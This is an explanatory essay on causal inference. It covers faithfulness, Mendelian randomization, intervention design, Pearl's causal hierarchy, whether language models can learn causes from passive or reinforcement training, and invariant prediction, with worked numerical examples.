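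Exact cancellation can lead a researcher using this method to get the direction of causation wrong. Suppose Z = 2X + E and Y = −6X + 3Z + U, where E and U are independent leftover terms. The two routes from X to Y cancel, leaving Y = 3E + U. X and Y are then uncorrelated, but each is correlated with Z, just as the gas and the igniter are with the flame. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would conclude that Y causes Z, when Z actually causes Y.

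Weinberger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a fallible strategy for choosing models, but think the causal Markov condition may be a general truth about the world. They seem right that faithfulness can fail, because some devices are designed to make causal influences cancel out. On a cold day a thermostat turns up the heating just enough to offset the weather, so the indoor temperature can be statistically unrelated to the outdoor temperature even though heat is escaping through the walls.

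Limited data also cause problems. To check whether A and C are independent given ten other variables, a researcher has to compare cases that match on all ten, and a small dataset has few of them. Eberhardt and colleagues warn that these methods tend to be unreliable when most variables are connected.

Other methods try to find which of two variables causes the other, where independence gives no clue. They assume that whatever determines the cause is separate from the mechanism by which the cause produces its effect. If a country builds more weather stations in the mountains, the average altitude of the stations that record 5 degrees will change, but the average temperature at 1,000 metres won't. This suggests that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. According to Weinberger and colleagues, such methods do well above chance on pairs whose direction is already known. They need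 extra assumptions, such as that some of the quantities do not follow a normal distribution, so they wouldn't separate the algebraic models above.

### Estimating an experiment that nobody ran

Sometimes a cause varies naturally in almost the way it would in an experiment. An *instrument* for X is a variable that changes X, is unrelated to the confounders of X and Y, and affects Y only through X. An instrument doesn't have to be the only influence on X, so it can fail Woodward's condition M1 and still be useful.

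Suppose the effects are linear. Each unit of the instrument raises X by *a*, and each unit of X raises Y by *b*, so each unit of the instrument raises Y by *ab*. No confounder links the instrument to X or Y, so a researcher can estimate both *a* and *ab* from the records, then divide *ab* by *a* to get *b*. This works even if an unmeasured confounder distorts the correlation between X and Y.

*Mendelian randomization* uses genes as instruments. A child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, much like the coin toss in a trial. *Mendelian randomization for cardiovascular diseases* (Larsson, Butterworth and Burgess, 2023), a review of the method, uses the example of calcium in the blood and heart disease. Some people inherit genetic variants that slightly raise their calcium. Suppose, with invented figures, that a variant raises calcium by 0.02 units and the risk of a heart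 attack by 0.1 percentage points. The estimated effect of a one-unit rise in calcium is then 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 percentage points.

Researchers can test whether a variant is associated with higher calcium. They can partly check that it is unrelated to confounders by looking for correlations with known ones. But they can't directly test the assumption that it affects the heart only through calcium, so they have to argue for it from biology. Many genes have several effects. If a variant linked to coffee drinking is also linked to smoking, researchers who use it may attribute heart disease to coffee when smoking caused it.

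Choosing variants therefore involves a trade-off. To study alcohol, some researchers use only variants in the genes for the enzymes that break it down. Some of these variants cause flushing and a faster pulse after drinking, which is unpleasant, so people who have them drink less. Other researchers use every variant associated with drinking, which gives more statistical power, but in one large British database that wider set was also associated with smoking. Power matters because most variants have very small effects. The gene region with the largest effect on body mass index explains less than 0.5% of the variation in it among people of European ancestry, and 941 variants together explain about 6%.

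In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward suggests that inferring causes from observational data means working out what an experiment would have shown. To judge such a study, we should therefore ask which experiment it stands in for. Genetic studies of calcium estimate the effect of slightly higher calcium over a whole lifetime, while a trial of supplements measures the effect of taking pills for a few years. *Low-density lipoprotein cholesterol and risk of COPD*, a genetic study of cholesterol and lung disease, likewise warns that the method doesn't reflect the effects of short-term interventions. Larsson and colleagues report that higher calcium went with more heart attacks in genetic studies, in studies that followed patients over time and in a combined analysis of three trials. This agreement is more convincing than any one of the studies because their likely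 errors are different.

Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, counted about 16,000 papers on the method by mid-2025. They inspected about a hundred of the most recent and found that the large majority showed signs of low quality. Many did not discuss the assumption that a genetic difference in a risk factor has the same effects as a change in diet or treatment would, though the comparison with an experiment depends on it. Free software and public data have made the calculations easy. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* lists poorly chosen genetic variants and research questions that don't suit the method among the common faults. Leading journals also published studies that used a new, non-linear version of the method, and clinical guidelines drew on them. Other researchers later found serious flaws, and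 the journals retracted the papers.

### Hard and soft interventions

Randomising X removes the influence of every confounder, including those that nobody has thought of. It also shows the direction of causation, since anything that still varies with X must be an effect of X. But it hides the usual causes of X. Someone who sets a barometer's needle at random learns that the needle doesn't affect the air pressure, but can't learn from the same experiment that the pressure affects the needle.

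Randomising is a *hard* intervention because it cuts X off from its usual causes. A *soft* intervention changes X while those causes continue to act. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give the example of income and health. Assigning people's whole income at random would be very expensive, and it would be unethical to give some of them too little to live on. Researchers could instead give randomly chosen people an extra $10,000 a year on top of whatever they earn. Soft interventions may be the only kind possible on beliefs. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can make a person's belief independent of that person's other beliefs and experiences, but new evidence can shift it.

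A soft intervention doesn't remove confounding. Social background affects both income and health, so richer people in the experiment might be healthier even if money did nothing for them. The right comparison is between people who received the extra $10,000 and people who didn't, whatever their total income, which uses the random payment like an instrumental variable.

### How many experiments are enough?

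Suppose an agent knows nothing about how N variables are related and wants the whole causal graph. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured common causes and no loops, that the causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold, that every variable can be randomised, and that there is enough data to detect every independence. They prove that if each experiment randomises at most one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any N above 2, and that some graphs require that many. (Two variables can also require two experiments.)

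Take three genes, A, B and C. Unknown to the biologist, C affects both A and B, and B affects A.

| Experiment | What the biologist sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise A | A is unrelated to B and C, but B and C are correlated | A affects neither B nor C; B and C are directly connected |
| Randomise B | B is correlated with A but not with C, and A and C are correlated | B affects A but not C; A and C are directly connected |

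B and C are connected and B doesn't affect C, so C affects B. By the same reasoning, C affects A. B must affect A directly, because the only other route would go through C. The biologist has the whole graph after two experiments, without randomising C.

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case. Suppose every pair of the N variables is directly connected and, by bad luck, each variable the experimenter picks is an effect of all those not yet picked. Each experiment then shows that the chosen variable affects none of the remaining ones, but gives no information about the directions among them. After N − 2 experiments, two variables remain, and the arrow between them could still point either way.

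Randomising several variables at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment that randomises one variable of a pair but not the other shows whether the first affects the second, and one that randomises neither shows whether they are connected. Randomising both reveals nothing about how they are related, so the experimenter has to divide the variables up differently each time. If four variables are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first experiment can randomise the two whose labels start with 1, and the second the two whose labels end with 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. The variable labelled 11 is randomised both times, so the experimenter also needs a third round, without randomising anything, to see what affects it.

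Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005, that this approach is the best possible in the worst case. It takes log₂N experiments, rounded down, plus one. This includes the round of observation, which is necessary only when N is a power of two.

With soft interventions, a single experiment is enough. Eberhardt and Scheines show that the experimenter can apply independent soft interventions to N − 1 variables at once. These interventions remove no arrows, and each one forms a collider with the usual causes of the variable it acts on, which reveals the directions of the arrows. But this method requires more data, because the experimenter has to test for independence among more variables at a time. It can also fail if there are hidden confounders.

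Hidden confounders and loops are common, so it matters what happens without the assumptions that exclude them. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, show that an experimenter can drop those assumptions, and faithfulness too, if every effect is linear. For each pair of variables, one experiment must then randomise the first and not the second, and another the second and not the first. This takes surprisingly few extra experiments:

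| Variables | Hard, one at a time | Hard, any number at once | Hard, any number at once, with confounders and loops allowed but linear effects | Soft, any number at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

With 100 variables, the experiments in the third and fourth columns may randomise around half of the variables at once, which is often impractical. The 2005 paper also has a formula for experiments that can randomise at most *k* variables, but its results are too high. For 1,024 variables and a limit of 32, it implies that the worst case needs 111 experiments, but 62 are enough. An experimenter can arrange the variables in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, then randomise 31 of the rows and 31 of the columns, one per experiment. Any two variables are in different rows or different columns, so some experiment randomises one without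 the other, and most of the other experiments randomise neither. Hyttinen and colleagues give the correct bounds, which mathematicians had worked out decades earlier for another purpose. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) cites a later estimate of roughly (N/k) × log N, with the logarithm to base N/k, which comes to 64 here. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) proves lower bounds on the number of experiments that hold even for experimenters who adapt their choices or make them at random.

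All these figures are for the hardest graphs, and most real systems have fewer connections. For example, suppose observation has narrowed the possibilities to A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. A single experiment that randomises B identifies the right graph, because it changes only C in the first case, only A in the second and both in the third. The figures also assume unlimited data. An experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose between a few large experiments and many small ones, and the theorems don't show how to make that choice.

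### A procedure for testing a causal model

An agent can put these ideas together as follows:

1. Choose variables that someone could change separately, and write down at least two causal models that fit what is already known.
2. Find an intervention for which the models predict different results.
3. Carry it out, and check that the action really was an intervention.
4. Repeat it under different background conditions.
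5. Change or drop the models that predicted wrongly, and start again.

Suppose a grower records that tomato plants given plant food yield 3 kilograms each and the others yield 2. One model is that the food adds a kilogram. Another is that the food does nothing and the fed plants yield more because they are in the sunniest bed. If the grower tosses a coin to decide whether to feed each plant, the first model predicts a difference of 1 kilogram and the second predicts none. If the difference turns out to be half a kilogram in the sunny bed and zero in a shady one, both models are wrong, and the grower needs a new one in which the food works only with enough sun.

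The grower's own actions can fail to be interventions in several ways. One failure can occur at step 1, if "plant food" covers products with different effects. The action then has no single effect to measure, just as a change in total cholesterol has none.

Most failures occur at step 3. If the grower dissolves the food in water, the fed plants also get more water, which may itself raise the yield. Eberhardt and Scheines mention such "fat-hand" interventions, in which one action changes two variables together. In medicine, a treatment can also change patients' expectations, which can affect how they fare, as the placebo effect shows. The grower might also feed whichever plants look healthiest, so that health affects both the feeding and the yield. And rain might wash the food into the next row, where the plants were supposed to get none.

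At step 4, the grower may change the action along with the background, for instance by using a stronger dose in the shady bed. The grower then can't separate the effect of shade from the effect of the dose when comparing the beds.

Step 5 has a less obvious problem, because an agent that learns starts to act on what it has learned. Suppose a doctor comes to believe that a drug works and gives it mainly to the patients who seem to need it most. With invented figures, the next 200 patients might look like this:

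| Patients | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 90 | 45 (50%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 76 (76%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among both the severely ill patients and the others, but overall the recovery rate was 22 points lower for patients who took it than for those who didn't. The doctor's choices were not interventions, because the severity of the illness influenced both the treatment and the recovery. We can still learn the drug's effect from the records if the doctor wrote down how ill each patient was and treatment was random within each group, by comparing treated and untreated patients in the same group. If the doctor had treated every severely ill patient and none of the others, there would be nothing to compare within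 either group.

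## Can a system trained only on recorded data learn causes?

People and machines that never treat anyone can still learn from a doctor's records of treatments and recoveries. A *language model* is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of its training is *passive*, meaning it learns from records it had no part in producing. Researchers disagree about whether such a program can learn causes or only correlations.

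### Three levels of question

The sceptics' case starts with a hierarchy of questions. Pearl (2018) distinguishes three levels and presents seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. Applied to a drug, the levels are:

- *Association*: how many of the patients who took the drug recovered?
- *Intervention*: how many would recover if doctors gave it to everyone?
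- *Counterfactual*: this patient took the drug and died. Would the patient have lived without it?

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, so the answer has to keep that case's background conditions fixed. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U stands for the background conditions, and we observed X = 1 and Y = 5. Then U was 3, and Y would have been 7 if X had been 2.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. One of their examples shows why. Half of a group of patients choose to take a drug, and half of the patients recover whether they take it or not. At least three different causal models fit these records:

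| | Drug does nothing | Drug would save a quarter of patients | Drug saves half and kills half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among those who chose the drug | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery among those who didn't | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery if everyone gets the drug | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Recovery if nobody gets it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Would a patient who took it and died have lived without it? | No | No | Yes |

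In the middle column, the patients the drug would save are all among those who don't take it, so its benefit doesn't appear in the records. A randomised trial would reveal it. But no trial could distinguish the first column from the last, because the drug's benefits and harms cancel out in both arms.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* generalises this example. If a causal model is drawn at random, the probability that a lower level settles every question at a higher level is zero. There are exceptions between the second and third levels, as when an effect simply copies its cause, but none between the first and second. If the variables in a model are correlated, we can build another model in which a hidden common cause produces the same correlations and none of them affects another. If they are uncorrelated, we can add an effect that doesn't show up in the records, as in the middle column.

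More data of the same kind doesn't help a system learn causes. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Records of a million more students wouldn't show whether struggling students should work less, because aptitude may affect both the time students spend and the grades they get.

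The theorem shows that observation has to be combined with assumptions, such as faithfulness or a partly known causal graph, to learn causes. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that nobody can learn causes from observation. It applies to any learner, including a person who only watches, but only when the data are purely observational. Recorded data can also describe interventions, as the report of a drug trial does, so a program that learns from such reports isn't confined to the first level.

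### Causal parrots

Text contains causal claims as well as data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Its example is the real correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has. Numbers alone can't rule out that chocolate produces laureates. But a program that has read that national wealth explains both can correctly answer, without analysing any figures, that handing out chocolate would win no prizes.

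To describe this, Zečević and colleagues define a *meta* causal model, whose variables include causal facts about another model. One such variable is whether a text contains the sentence "altitude affects temperature". A program can learn from correlations among such sentences that the right answer to "Does altitude affect temperature?" is yes. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only in this way, when the fact was in the training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They conclude that language models are "causal parrots".

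They concede that this would be extremely hard to prove, because someone would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best strategy in training. They tested the models' answers instead. In one test, the prompt stated a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and then asked whether A causes C. On 20 such questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 45%, two other models scored 50% and 20%, and the newer GPT-4 scored 100%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had trained on their questions, which were already online.

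A smaller test used chains of invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. Because the words were invented, GPT-4 can't have been repeating a recorded fact about them. It probably learned the general pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" from text, as a defender of the conjecture could point out. But applying a general rule to a new case is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. The conjecture is interesting only if it rules this out, in which case GPT-4's answers count against it.

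The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues hold a related view. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) write that language models can make some causal inferences because people with causal models wrote the text. A program might learn that the words "fire" and "smoke" often appear together without learning that fire causes smoke. Young children, by contrast, build new causal models of things around them. This seems right about where the knowledge in text comes from. But most adults also learned from other people that smoking causes cancer, and we don't usually say that they fail to know it. It is more useful to ask what a learner can do with knowledge learned from others in a situation that nobody has written about.

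Woodward has been more cautious than either group. In his comment on The Brains Blog, he supposes without argument that deep learning algorithms, the kind behind language models, learn only associations. If they do, he thinks their ability to learn causes is limited. He adds that the successful methods for inferring causes use further structure, such as causal graphs.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

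In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether passive training could teach a program *how to find* causes. They compare this to reading about past experiments in a textbook and then running new ones as a scientist.

Their simplest experiment used a simulated system of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph with new strengths for its arrows. An expert program first intervened on every variable in turn, setting it to 4 or −4, and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and chose the best intervention. The learning agent trained only on records of these episodes, learning to predict the expert's next action without acting itself.

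The researchers excluded from the training data any system in which D affected E, even indirectly, although common causes could still make the two correlated. They then let the agent act in systems where E depended mainly on D. To do well, it had to find through its own experiments that changing D changed E, and then use this new link. It earned close to the maximum reward.

Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four simpler strategies that might also have done well. In an invented example, setting A to 4 raised E by 3, and setting D to −4 lowered E by 6. One strategy repeats the action that gave the highest E, so it would set A to 4. Another repeats the action that changed E the most, but reverses it if E fell, so it would set D to 4. The other two pick the variable most strongly correlated with E, one controlling for the other variables and one not. These strategies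 often agree with the expert, but the agent matched the expert significantly more often than any of them did.

Follow-up tests show what this ability depended on:

- When the researchers replaced the experiments with mere observation, in both training and testing, performance fell sharply.
- The original training data contained 1,277 different graphs. With 428, the agent coped less well with new links, and with 195 it did poorly.
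- With ten variables, and a cue showing which five mattered, the agent experimented on the right five even when it had never met that combination.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training records contained interventions and their results. Passive training taught the agent a method for finding causes. Using that method, the agent intervened on D and learned that it affected E. Pearl had argued that a system stays at the first level of the hierarchy as long as it only optimises some property of the observed data. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data from an experiment are still interventional when someone else ran the experiment.

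Explanations in words also helped. In another simulated world, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features. It had to find out which feature mattered by changing objects with a "magic wand". Agents learned to do this more readily if their training also required them to predict explanations such as "the latent feature is shape". In a variant without the wand, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in all three features, so rewards alone could not show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. As with the earlier "loop hole", the explanations supplied information that the confounded data lacked, but here the agents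 applied what they had learned to new objects.

Finally, the researchers tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of a verbal version of the game. For instance, only colour and shape might matter in the examples, while texture mattered in the test. Chinchilla could handle the new feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had chosen the best of ten prompts for each condition. They also found it important that the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in the same order, so Chinchilla was following an experimental routine more than designing one.

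Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as acting. The causal systems in their experiments were small and had no loops, and the agent had exactly the inputs and actions it needed. In the five-variable system, the agent could choose among only ten interventions, while a scientist first has to decide which variables to consider.

### Does varying words amount to an experiment?

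Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes a stronger claim for ordinary text prediction. He argues that language models learn by *variational induction*, an old method of finding causes by changing one circumstance at a time and noting which changes affect the outcome. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called its central rule the method of difference. By this rule, if two situations are alike except that one contains a spark, and only that one ends in an explosion, the spark made the difference.

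For a language model, the circumstances are the earlier tokens and their positions, and the outcome is the next token. Replacing "France" with "Spain" in "The capital of France is" changes the next word, while adding "as everyone knows" doesn't. With enough varied text, training can identify which earlier words affect the next one. Pietsch thinks this is a better explanation than Pearl's framework of how language models pick up causal structure, because the models don't calculate with the do-operator. He also sees a close parallel between this kind of learning and experiment.

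A word can make a difference to what follows in a text even when the thing it describes has no effect on what happens in the world. Suppose a program trains on harbour logs that record the barometer reading and the weather but not the air pressure. Changing "low" to "high" in the log changes which word should come next, though moving the barometer's needle would not change the storm. The program could learn this from logs that also recorded the pressure, or that included days when someone clamped the needle.

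Pietsch says that the causal structure in text represents relationships in the world if the texts are adequately chosen. His claim depends heavily on that condition, because the people who wrote a billion documents did not isolate suspected causes as an experimenter does. His account plausibly describes how the programs learn which words matter, but whether they also learn causes depends on what the writers recorded.

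### When the expert knew something the learner doesn't

Passive training can also go wrong when the records come from experts. Suppose there are two slot machines. One pays out on 75% of plays and the other on 25%, and which one is better changes at random each day. An expert knows which is better and plays it all day. A program trains on records of the expert's plays and payouts, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

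In every record, the expert stays with the first machine played. A program that imitates this perfectly will start with each machine half the time, since the expert used each on half the days. It will then never switch, even after three losses in a row, when the chance that it has the good machine is only 1 in 28. On average it wins 50% of the time, while the expert wins 75%.

The mistake is to treat an action as an observation. The expert's choice of the left machine is conclusive evidence that the machine is good, but the program's own choice is no evidence, just as a clamped barometer needle is no evidence about air pressure. What the expert knows is a confounder because it affects both the choice of machine and the payouts.

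In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors use a symptom to decide which patients get a drug. They choose well, so survival is more than 40 percentage points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. But survival would be 40% if nobody were treated and only 25% if everybody were. If the records omit the symptom, a program that picks the treatment with the best recorded results will recommend the drug to everybody. A program that imitates the doctors will treat the right number of patients but can't tell which ones to treat.

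As Lampinen and colleagues report, Pedro Ortega and others analysed this problem in 2021 and proposed a remedy. The learner acts, and the expert shows what the right action would have been in the situation the learner has reached. This requires an expert during training, so recorded demonstrations aren't enough. The agent in the five-variable system avoided the problem because the expert's choices were based on experiments that were also in the record. Much ordinary text leaves out such evidence. A doctor's note may record which drug a patient got but not the pallor that prompted the choice.

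### Recalling, working out and discovering

"Learning causes" can mean recalling a recorded causal fact, working out a new one from given data, or discovering one by acting. Evidence about one of these abilities shows little about the others.

The sceptics readily grant that language models can recall what they learned in training, and this has practical uses. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, note that when variables have meaningful names, such as "unemployment rate", a language model tends to propose economically plausible interventions before any special training. But recall can also distort a test of reasoning, because a model may answer from memory and ignore the information in the prompt. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a way to tell which source a model is using. The prompt redefines the iPhone as a Google product and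 ends with "iPhone was developed by", which the model has to complete. The answer "Apple" comes from memory and "Google" from the prompt.

The Corr2Cause test uses abstract variables so that memorized facts can't help. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the task is to decide whether a causal claim holds in *every* causal graph that fits. For example, suppose A and C are independent but each is correlated with B, as in the collider pattern of the gas, the igniter and the flame. Then A must directly cause B, given the usual assumptions and no hidden common causes.

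Early results supported the sceptics. One model trained on Corr2Cause questions scored 95 out of 100, but only 55 when researchers reworded the questions, and GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables. These are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed causes. Both models had apparently learned the style of the questions. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) then tested models that reason at length before answering, without training them on the questions. Their prompts set out a standard method: find which pairs of variables are directly connected, identify the colliders, orient any other arrows that can be oriented, and check the claim against the result.

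| System | Help in the prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 20 |
| GPT-4 | No worked-out method | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Method in one prompt | 65 |
| o3-mini | Method in one prompt | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt for each step | 80 |
| o3-mini | One prompt for each step | 84 |

GPT-4 didn't get the same instructions, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models. It does show that models could make a causal inference whose answer they could not have looked up. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

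Models of the same period also did well at identifying the causes of particular events. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) took the diagrams that philosophers use for puzzles like the one about the two gunmen and described them in plain text. They report that chatbots, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, correctly named the causes in cases that philosophers still debate. The full test had only 25 diagrams, and many came from a well-known book that the models may have trained on.

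Small networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers control everything in the training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a GPT-style network on descriptions of simulated causal systems. For some systems, the training data included the results of interventions but no counterfactual questions. The network could still answer counterfactual questions about those systems, so it must have combined what it had learned about each system with a general method learned from others. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can also answer such questions from examples in the prompt, and that varied training data are an important factor. That fits the poor results of Lampinen's agent when it trained on few graphs.

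The evidence is weaker for networks that get only observations. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that very small networks learned the right pattern of independence among variables with a common cause, even in contexts held out of training. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart look for causes in sequences of events, such as vehicle fault records, using the independences that next-token models learn. These independences are still facts at Pearl's first level. They can narrow the possible graphs, and the order of events can narrow them further, but a hidden common cause can still mislead.

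*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) goes further and reports that networks trained to forecast can recover causal structure much better than the leading specialised methods in difficult cases, and that they improve with more data and more varied data. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar finding that did not hold up under further testing. Their forecasting network, which had a different design, seemed to recover causes, and to do so better when its data included interventions. But a plain linear model did as well or better. About 60% of the apparent benefit of interventions came from having more data, and the rest disappeared when the interventions fixed a variable at a value.

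The two studies used different networks, so both results may be correct. But Lade and colleagues were looking for *Granger causation*. X Granger-causes Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y. If nobody records the air pressure, a falling barometer Granger-causes storms. A network that found this link would forecast storms better, but its forecasts would be wrong if someone moved the needle.

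### Training on a model's own actions

The third ability, discovering causes by acting, is the one that passive training can prepare for but not replace. After a language model has learned from text, developers now usually train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts and training makes rewarded actions more likely. An action may be an answer to a mathematics problem or a command that runs a program.

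Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at Pearl's second level, because the learner intervenes. Reinforcement learning also corrects the mistake with the slot machines, because a program that plays for itself finds that its first choice wins only half the time and that switching after a run of losses improves its results. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with such training to develop more reliable causal strategies than models trained only passively.

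Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to choose interventions, using the outcomes of interventions in simulated systems. At each step the model proposed four interventions, a program tried them, and training favoured the most informative over the least informative. On systems with 30 variables, the model's interventions left errors about a third as large as random ones did. But the model was given the correct causal graph from the start, so it only helped to measure the strength of known causes. The result does not show how well language models choose experiments without the graph.

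Reinforcement learning has limits of its own. As Yiu and colleagues report, Woodward considers it a specific and narrow form of causal learning, since it links a learner's own actions to its own rewards. Someone who has learned that pressing a switch brings food may not know what else the switch does, or what would happen if the wind pressed it. Acting in one setting also gives no direct evidence about another. A model that has run a million programs has learned from its own interventions what a line of code does, but for what a drug does to blood pressure it still depends on other people's trials. (Whether an agent that copes well with many changes must have learned a causal model is the subject of a separate theorem.)

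An experiment could measure how much a model gains from choosing its own interventions. Researchers could build simulated systems with invented variable names and a hidden common cause, then train two copies of a model on them. The first copy would choose its interventions, and the second would read the first one's records. Both would then be tested on new systems where they could experiment. If they did equally well, reading about interventions would be enough to learn how to find causes, at least in systems of that kind. If the second copy did worse, the difference would have to come from choosing the interventions, because both copies would have trained on the same data.

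## Does training for invariance find causes?

Records from one place often fit several causal models, but records from several places can sometimes rule some of them out. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to use this by training programs to keep only the relationships that hold in every *environment*, meaning every set of conditions the data come from, such as a hospital, a country, a year or an experiment. They hope that causal relationships will hold in all of them while mere correlations change.

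*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network can do well by using the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that the link with grass is unreliable. Researchers usually lose this clue because they shuffle data from different sources together before training.

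### Rain, river and gauge

The standard example of the idea, from the same paper, has three variables. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. To make it concrete, let X1 be rainfall, Y the level of a river and X2 the reading of a gauge in the river, each measured as a departure from its average:

- X1 = rainfall, with variance σ²
- Y = X1 + U, where U stands for the river's other causes and also has variance σ²
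- X2 = Y + V, where V is the gauge's error, with variance 1

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Suppose σ² is 1 in valley A and 4 in valley B, where conditions vary more. The best straight-line prediction of Y from another variable has a slope equal to their covariance divided by that variable's variance. For rainfall, the slope is σ²/σ², which is always 1. For the gauge, the slope is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which differs between the valleys.

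| River level predicted from | Valley A | Valley B |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 × rainfall | 1 × rainfall |
| Gauge | 0.67 × gauge | 0.89 × gauge |
| Both | 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × gauge | 0.2 × rainfall + 0.8 × gauge |

The rainfall slope is the same in both valleys because it comes straight from the equation for Y. A unit of rain adds a unit to the river's level, however much the rain varies. The gauge slope predicts a cause from its effect, so it depends on how much of the variation in the gauge readings is due to the river and how much to error. When the gauge reads 3, the best guess for the river's level is 2 in valley A, where the river seldom rises as high as 3, and 2.67 in valley B.

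Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average squared error. With equal amounts of data from each valley, it gives roughly the rule 0.29 × rainfall + 0.71 × gauge. This rule's average squared error is 0.59 in valley A and 0.84 in valley B, far lower than the 1 and 4 for rainfall alone. In a third valley, like A but with a poor gauge whose error variance is 25, the pooled rule's error rises to 12.8, while the rainfall rule's stays at 1.

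### Testing every set of predictors

Economists had long studied relationships that survive changes elsewhere in a system, under the name "autonomy", as *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) recounts. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a chosen variable Y:

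1. List the variables that might be direct causes, and form every possible set of them, including the empty set.
2. For each set, predict Y from its members in each environment.
3. Reject the set if the slopes, or the spread of the remaining errors, differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

Suppose the valleys differ only in the variance of rainfall, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. The river's other causes and the gauge's error have variance 1 in both.

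| Set | Slopes in A | Slopes in B | Error variance in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | None | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Survives |
| Gauge | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Survives |

Two sets survive, and only rainfall belongs to both, so the method correctly reports rainfall. Reporting only the variables that belong to every surviving set keeps the method from reporting the gauge. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes survives at least 95% of the time, and whenever it survives, every variable the method reports is a true cause.

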